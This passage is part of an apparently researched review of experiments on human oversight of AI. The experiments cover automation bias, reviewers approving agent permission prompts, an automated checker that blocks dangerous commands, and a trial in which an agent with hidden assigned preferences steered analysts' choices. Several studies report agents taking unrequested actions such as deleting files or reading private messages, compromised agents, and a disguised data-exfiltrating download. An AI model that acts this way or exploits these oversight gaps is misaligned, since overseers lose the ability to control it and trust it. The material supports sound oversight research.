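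In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they separated good changes of answer from bad ones, and counted only easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

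| Share of disagreements with the AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Both percentages are shares of all disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. People must also have rejected more than 45% of the right advice they disagreed with, so excessive trust was the smaller problem in this task.

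Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, and the groups differed in other ways, such as when they took the survey (2025 for the cadets, 2022 for the public). The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but not at accepting right advice. A warning not to trust the machine could therefore lead people to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

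Distrusting a machine can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Experience may make people less likely to follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and doctors on ear infections. The more experienced participants were less often misled by the supposed AI and less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI's advice was right.

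### When a person and a machine do better together

If people reject some good advice and accept some bad, a person with a machine may do worse than the machine alone. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have used it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

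Later trials were more favourable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI reliably outperformed the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It compares people working with AI to people alone, and also to whichever does better alone, people or AI. Its main figures, as reported in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, come from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate gain. But they did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses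 were larger in tasks that involved making decisions.

Combinations of people and AI also tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. This may be because people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the machine. If so, human review will add least to accuracy where the machine is better than its reviewers, which is also where organizations are most likely to automate.

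But average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 80. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation, they are right in ten more cases but catch none of the machine's ten errors. A second reviewer might catch the two errors that would ruin somebody's life but wrongly overrule five harmless recommendations. Many organizations would prefer the second reviewer, even though that reviewer is right in only 87 cases.

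### What reduces automation bias

Cognitive forcing measures are meant to protect people's judgment by making them use it before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures, including a forced wait before the advice appeared. Taken together, the measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which suggests users would resist them in daily work.

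Deciding before seeing the machine's advice only partly protects people from following it when it is wrong. The doctors in the skin study all recorded an answer before seeing the model's, and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the model was wrong. Deciding first also takes time. The clerk in the loan example would have to classify each job before seeing the system's label, so the lender would save less work by automating that step.

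*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. If an AI marks a suspicious spot on an image, a doctor can look at the spot, but checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis may take almost as much work as making the diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either unaided or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working unaided. Neither a single diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications clearly improved accuracy. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the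 list gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a single unexplained diagnosis. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. The radiologists' advantage with the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers analysed only cases in which every kind of output was equally right or wrong. The comparison is fragile because each kind of output contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

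In other studies, explanations did not help. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the image that led to the AI's answer did not significantly reduce this effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise.

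Making the machine more accurate prevents errors but can make the remaining ones harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support the view that the most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently. That view fits the rest of the evidence better than a general preference for more explanation. Such a design would give the loan officer a link to the original payslips instead of a longer justification of the refusal.

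In an October 2026 review, Sánchez judges the evidence of harm from automation bias to be only suggestive, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The evidence that AI improves detection in some narrow medical tasks is stronger and comes from large trials. Sánchez warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so weak evidence of harm does not show that the tools are safe. One author selected the studies, so the review is a better guide to their quality than to how many exist.

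### From one recommendation to a chain

In these experiments, accepting a wrong recommendation does not change the next case. A radiologist who gives one mammogram the wrong grade still sees the next one unaltered. In the loan chain, however, accepting the label "irregular" changes the figures that everyone sees afterwards, so even an officer with no automation bias could find nothing wrong on the screen.

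The experiments also usually give people enough evidence to detect the error. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft rounds from their analysis of automation bias because a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. That was reasonable for a study of bias, but reviewers can routinely face the same problem when a chain of automated steps passes on totals and summaries.

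Scoring each answer separately has a similar limitation. A researcher with an answer key for each step would give the loan clerk full marks, even though the refusal was wrong.

These results also can't simply be used as the catch rate in a calculation of how errors accumulate. In the skin study, doctors resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but that figure covers only doctors who already had the right answer, and each question was independent of earlier answers. To measure a catch rate for a chain of steps, researchers would have to let each accepted error alter the later steps, then check whether anyone stopped the wrong result.

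## Experiments on people approving an agent's actions

Experiments with AI agents come closer to a real chain of steps because participants review something that earlier steps produced, such as a proposed command or a finished piece of work. In four such experiments published in 2026, catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, partly because people approve wrong actions for different reasons. They may be tired of answering prompts, or the screen may leave out information they need. Sometimes they don't look for the available evidence or don't understand it.

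### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered the usual permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

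Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated checker that can replace the prompts, and it blocked 937 (89%). It blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, and another 800 that they approved:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

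If each command had needed approval from both the checker and the tester, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than with the checker alone. A person who saw only the commands that the checker had passed might do better, or might assume that the checker had already caught any problems.

The testers were not working on their own projects and risked no loss from a mistake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article announces that the checker will replace manual approval as the default. The article reports how often the checker blocked dangerous commands in the experiment but not how often it blocked harmless ones, and a checker that blocked everything would score 100% on the reported measure.

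In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But Willison points out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader safety claims. Willison's test case is a software package with instructions to download some "model files" before running the tests. The download tool secretly copies out the user's data. The command looks like routine preparation, so a person reading the prompt would be unlikely to stop it either.

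The commands in Anthropic's experiment were local violations, visible in the prompt itself, so the 13.6% can't be explained by history that the testers couldn't see.

### How much fatigue explains

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This drop is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in these experiments, but it explains few of the misses. If all the testers had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have stopped about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands that got past them.

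This calculation covers only the fatigue that built up during the session. Professional testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through permission prompts (Claude Code users approve 97% of them in real work), and that habit would lower the early rate too. The decline may also have other causes. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least.

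People did much better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the request.

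The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. This probably helped, as did the high share of actions that deserved a refusal. Participants spent only about eight seconds on each action.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of 34 people allowed it. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of unrequested actions instead of 40%. But 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

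Two other groups in the experiment answered fewer prompts. In one, a language model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. In the second, each person first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
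|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither of the groups with fewer prompts blocked more, so the number of prompts was probably not the main problem. The group that set its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Seventeen of the 35 members allowed at least one action that they had earlier said the agent should never take. The group still felt in control, and its ratings did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

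Yan cannot say why this group approved so much. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected by them. Yan also added participants to the group later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among those assigned at random. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond by the fiftieth prompt. Still, the results suggest that asking people fewer questions won't automatically make them answer more carefully.

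### Putting the missing information on the screen

An alert person can still approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

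Hossain and colleagues measured how much better people judge an agent's requests when the approval screen shows more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each person one of four approval screens. Everyone judged 12 requests from agents handling email, documents or purchases. Six were legitimate and six broke the user's instructions, some through cumulative violations like the invoice file sent to the auditor.

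| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

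In the invoice case, the organized screen shows the user's restriction word for word at the top. Above the buttons, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send the attachment to the auditor. Reviewers can open the underlying events. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so reviewers still have to check the consequence of approval against the restriction.

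Adding facts reduced unsafe approvals the most, by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log. Organizing the facts reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The organized screen may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. Each screen had only 20 users, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and the paper does not say that they assigned people to screens at random.

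Fuller screens also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. This would matter more in an office than in the experiment, where half the requests were unsafe. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and the rates from the experiment still apply. Replacing the short description with the organized screen would stop about 31 more unsafe requests and block about 580 more legitimate ones. The estimate of 580 is rough because it is based on a difference of seven approvals out of 120. Still, a manager who saw nearly twenty more legitimate requests blocked for each additional unsafe one stopped might switch back to the short description.

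With the full log, people still approved 10 of 40 local violations, even though the instructions and the offending detail were both on the screen. With the organized screen, they approved 7 of 40. People approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations with the full log and 22 of 80 with the organized screen.

Some violations depended on a connection running through several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 of these with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a connection. That is plausible, but the numbers are small, and the experiment shows only that organizing the facts produced no visible gain on these violations. People using the log approved 23% of them, compared with 32.5% of unsafe requests overall, so these were apparently not the hardest cases.

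### Evidence that nobody looks for

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, so they had everything they needed to review the result and change it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which the supplied checks reported. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but was not caught by the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

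In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Reading the code carefully would also reveal the defect.

The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how far the checking had got in each case:

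| How far the programmer got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer never produced any evidence of the defect. In five others, the programmer misread the evidence. Most of those who failed had done some checking, so a log of their activity would have looked like diligent review. Some asked the agent to check the code or write the tests, so it is unclear whether anyone had thought about what could go wrong.

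Programmers' confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying failures. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. The time they took was a better indicator. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

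In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and confidence. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. The evidence was on the screen, so the programmers' errors are more likely to come from failing to understand it than errors in most of the gym tasks.

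The programmers who worked with the agent improved as the session went on, the opposite of the pattern in Anthropic's experiment. They fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions performed. About 92% made some extra check in the first round and 91% in the second, but the later checks more often exposed the defect. Feedback and practice could have contributed, as could suspicion, since one participant concluded that the tasks might contain a trap. The clerk in the loan example gets no feedback about which refusals were wrong.

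A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, one correct task was enough to restore their trust, and an agent that is usually right would restore it often.

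People absorbed in their own task may not be looking for problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. When the only protection was a warning at the start, fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong. An alert that interrupted the work at the suspicious moment raised this to one in four. Technical experts did no better than others, and the researchers suggest that the experts judged the quality of the agent's output but assumed the agent itself could be trusted.

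### Better displays and greater confidence

A display that guides people to the right evidence might solve this problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested several such displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser.

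The first study used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. They could watch every step but complained that the record was long and repetitive.

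In the second study, participants used three shorter displays to judge finished answers. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to sources, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the difference in results may be due to task difficulty.

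The participants' reasons are probably more informative than these percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". The discursive dilemma shows that this inference from sound parts to a sound whole can fail, and people made it most readily when the display emphasized the steps.

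For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the normal display and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the normal display for four answers and the display with the checklist for the other four.

| | Normal display | With the linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
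| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

The counts in the second row are derived from the averages that the paper reports. Participants caught no more wrong answers with the checklist than with the normal display. Overall accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two correct answers with the normal display and none with the checklist. Confidence rose most among people who were accepting a wrong answer, where it did the most harm. That increase was 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so its size is very uncertain. The interval for the overall rise in confidence includes zero.

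Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the checklist. But the checklist could also mislead them, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false.

Hossain and colleagues tested an organized screen that drew on a separate record of the agent's actions, and it gave a better result. People using it were slightly more accurate than those with the plain log, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The source of the evidence may explain the difference, but the comparison is not a fair test because the statements on the screen were always correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether reviewers catch them.

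### Comparing the explanations

None of these experiments measures all three causes at once. Their comparisons do give a rough idea of how much each change helps.

| Change | Wrong actions or results stopped |
|---|---|
| Counting only prompts early in the session (Anthropic) | From 13.6% to about 17% |
| Asking about 10 actions instead of 18 (Yan) | From 59.6% to 53.9% |
| Adding the missing facts (Hossain and colleagues) | From 45.0% to 67.5% |
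| Organizing the same facts (Hossain and colleagues) | From 67.5% to 75.8% |
| Adding a checklist based on the agent's account (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54.2% with and without it |
| Giving feedback between rounds (Dissanayake and colleagues) | From 27.8% to 51.4% |

Missing information looks like a larger cause of missed violations than fatigue within a session, at least for people who expect to find violations. But people still approved about a quarter to a third of unsafe requests when all the facts were on the screen, and well over half of the silent defects remained when programmers had the complete code. The programmers mostly failed to look for the evidence. The people reading the approval screens must have overlooked it or misjudged what it meant, and the approval counts don't show which.

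The percentages can't be added up to show how much each cause contributes, because the causes affect one another. A tired reviewer searches less, and a reviewer who finds nothing in fifty prompts has a good reason to stop searching. The frequency of violations may therefore matter more than anything in the table. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and they stopped 14% of these commands. In the other three main experiments, between a third and two thirds of the items had something wrong, and people stopped a far larger share of them, though the tasks also differed in many other ways. No experiment has yet varied only the frequency, which Hossain and colleagues recommend as a next step. They expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they usually are in real work.

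Remedies for one cause can also make another worse. The median decision took 33 seconds on the organized screen, twice as long as with the short description, and people found the screen considerably more demanding. At that speed, the loan clerk's 1,200 approvals a day would take 11 hours instead of 6 hours 40 minutes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off for a coding agent whose reviewer becomes less reliable as questions accumulate. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending only some, because the extra questions leave the reviewer with less attention for dangerous actions. This result is calculated rather than observed in people, so the best number of questions depends on how quickly real reviewers tire. Anthropic's two figures, 17% early on and 5% after 50 prompts, are a first measurement of this, but they come from people with nothing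 at stake.

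## Experiments on small choices that settle a recommendation

A dangerous command or an ignored refund is a mistake, so researchers can count how many people stop it. But many steps in a chain have no single right answer. The lender in the loan example could reasonably count half of irregular income, all of it, or a three-year average. If a series of such choices settles the outcome, whoever makes them has largely made the decision, even if a person approves each one and signs the result.

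### How far defensible choices can move a result

Social scientists have studied the effect of small choices without AI by giving many independent teams the same data and question. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "many-analysts" study in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each team had to decide which survey questions measured support, whether to count all immigrants or only new arrivals, which countries to include and which statistical model to fit.

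Most of the results differed less than the two extremes. Among 20 randomly selected teams, about 59% of the statistical models showed no clear effect, 22% showed a clear negative effect and 19% showed a clear positive one. Still, a minister who commissioned only one of these analyses could have received any of the three answers.

It is unclear how far the teams' opinions explain the spread in their results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that analysts' stated beliefs were not strongly associated with their results in the original many-analysts studies. But Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later re-analysis of the immigration data, which found that beliefs were associated with both the models the teams chose and the conclusions they reported.

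*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also found that AI analysts reached sharply different conclusions when testing the same hypothesis on the same data. The researchers gave some of the analysts a stake in a particular answer. An automated auditor then removed analyses that failed its checks, which narrowed the gap between the analysts' conclusions but did not close it. A reviewer who looks only for errors would likewise miss choices that change the result but are not errors.

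### The farm experiment

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert chooses what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article.

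The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidizes an advisory service, which about 40% of its members have joined, and its board wants to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. As 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains, the board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but never said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

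| Choice | One option | The other option | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Whether higher costs count against a bigger crop |
| Method | Compare members who joined with those who did not, adjusting for their differences | Compare how the two groups changed over time | How to allow for the possibility that better farms were more likely to join |
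| Farms covered | Those that joined | The whole membership | Whether the result describes volunteers or everyone |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more | Whether the result describes the average farm or the total crop |

An invented case with two farms shows how much the last choice alone can matter. The service raises output by 10% on a farm that grows 10 tonnes and by 1% on a farm that grows 90. The average gain per farm is 5.5%, which easily passes the board's test, but the gain in total production is 1.9%, which fails. Both figures are correct, so the result depends on whether the farms are weighted equally or by production.

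A separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

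Coin flips determined the agent's preference, so it carried no information about which option was better. This rules out an explanation that would be possible with an ordinary agent, that analysts agreed with it because both recognized the better option.

### From the four choices to the recommendation

Across the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. They would have matched it half the time by chance, so the 86% includes many choices they would have made anyway. A better measure of the agent's influence is that analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The coin flip that set the agent's side therefore decided roughly seven in ten choices.

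KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, so it usually didn't have to change anyone's mind. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this result is uncertain (p = 0.069, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no effect). Taken alone, this result would be reassuring because it suggests that the analysts made the main decision themselves.

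A further analysis undermines that reading. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending the service or ending it, using only the sides that the coin had assigned to the agent on the four analytical choices, not the side it had assigned on the recommendation. Their predictions were right for 82% of these recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 61%. With a 17-point effect, the agent's assigned side on the recommendation would by itself correctly predict only about 59% of the answers.

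The likely explanation is that the four choices, once an analyst had accepted them, determined whether the estimate fell above or below the board's threshold, and the recommendation mostly followed from that. A supervisor who checked whether the recommendation matched the estimate would usually have found that it did.

The 82% deserves less confidence than the 86%, though. It comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not committed to in advance. The analysis covers at most 50 people, which leaves a margin of error of at least ten percentage points in either direction. The four coin flips divide those people among 16 combinations, or about three people each, and with groups that small, a prediction can easily reflect chance. The analysis also leaves out anyone who chose the third option, a one-year trial of the service.

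The task also made small choices unusually influential, because each could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. If the service had raised productivity by 20% on every measure, the agent could have won all four arguments without changing the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that small choices can settle a decision when the result is close, but it gives little evidence of how often real decisions are that close.

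### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. The analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

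The 15% figure supports only limited conclusions. Someone who has to justify using yield per hectare will normally give a reason for it, and may not think to say where the reason came from. The sense of ownership may also be partly accurate, since the agent's preference about the recommendation had only a modest effect. An analyst could have drawn the conclusion alone, though from an estimate that the agent had largely shaped.

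A manager could not have told from these answers how much the AI agent had contributed. Experts can also give unreliable accounts of such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own professional judgment.

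### Persuasion or deference

One could object that the analysts did nothing wrong, because they heard an honest argument for a defensible option and accepted it, as people should with good arguments. None of the advice they received was wrong, unlike some of the advice in the experiments on automation bias.

The agent may even have improved the analyses. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Since the eleven chose their own group, they may have differed from the others in skill. But it is quite possible that the agent both prevented errors and took over the analysts' choices.

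Whether the analysts were persuaded matters a good deal in deciding whether to blame them, but less in judging how much control they had. An analyst persuaded by the case for yield per hectare would probably have been persuaded by the case for yield per unit of cost if the coin had landed the other way. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so an analyst could follow every argument carefully and still reach a conclusion that depended on which case the agent presented.

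Analysts who gave up an opinion after hearing the agent's case may well have been persuaded, but persuasion is a less convincing explanation for the 39% of decisions in which the analyst neither took a side nor asked about the alternative. Accepting the agent's choice can be sensible in those cases, since a busy analyst loses little when both options are reasonable. But the same reasoning applies to each of the four choices, which together decide whether the farmers keep their advisers. An experiment that gave some analysts the best case for both options would better distinguish persuasion from simply going along with the agent. If those analysts then agreed on the option with the stronger case, persuasion would look more likely.

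Fifty analysts are enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points, but too few to show which analysts resist it. IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less, and all of them were new to farming, whereas an agronomist might have had firm views about how to measure a harvest. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which matters little for the largest effect but more for the borderline ones.

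### Agents without assigned preferences

The experiment used coin flips to decide what each agent would argue for, which companies don't normally do, so it may exaggerate how one-sided an ordinary agent is. But an agent with no instructions to take sides still favors some options. In the researchers' check, such an agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten departments used it and accepted its choices, their reports would agree, and a reader might mistake that agreement for ten independent confirmations.

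Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse the immigration data 20 times. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code fitted almost three times as many models per run as Codex. The tasks may explain the difference from the farm experiment, since an agent that can try fifty models doesn't have to commit to one, whereas the farm analysts needed a single answer to each question.

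Their results also suggest that small choices do not always determine the overall conclusion. When the researchers gave the agents an anti-immigration outlook, the agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and verdicts. When told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates barely changed. The difference came from the last step, interpreting the estimates. Interpretation may have affected the human teams' written conclusions too, since their test results explained only about a third of the variation in those conclusions.

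By contrast, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data, across four fields including public health and political science. Prior beliefs probably matter more when the question leaves more room for interpretation.

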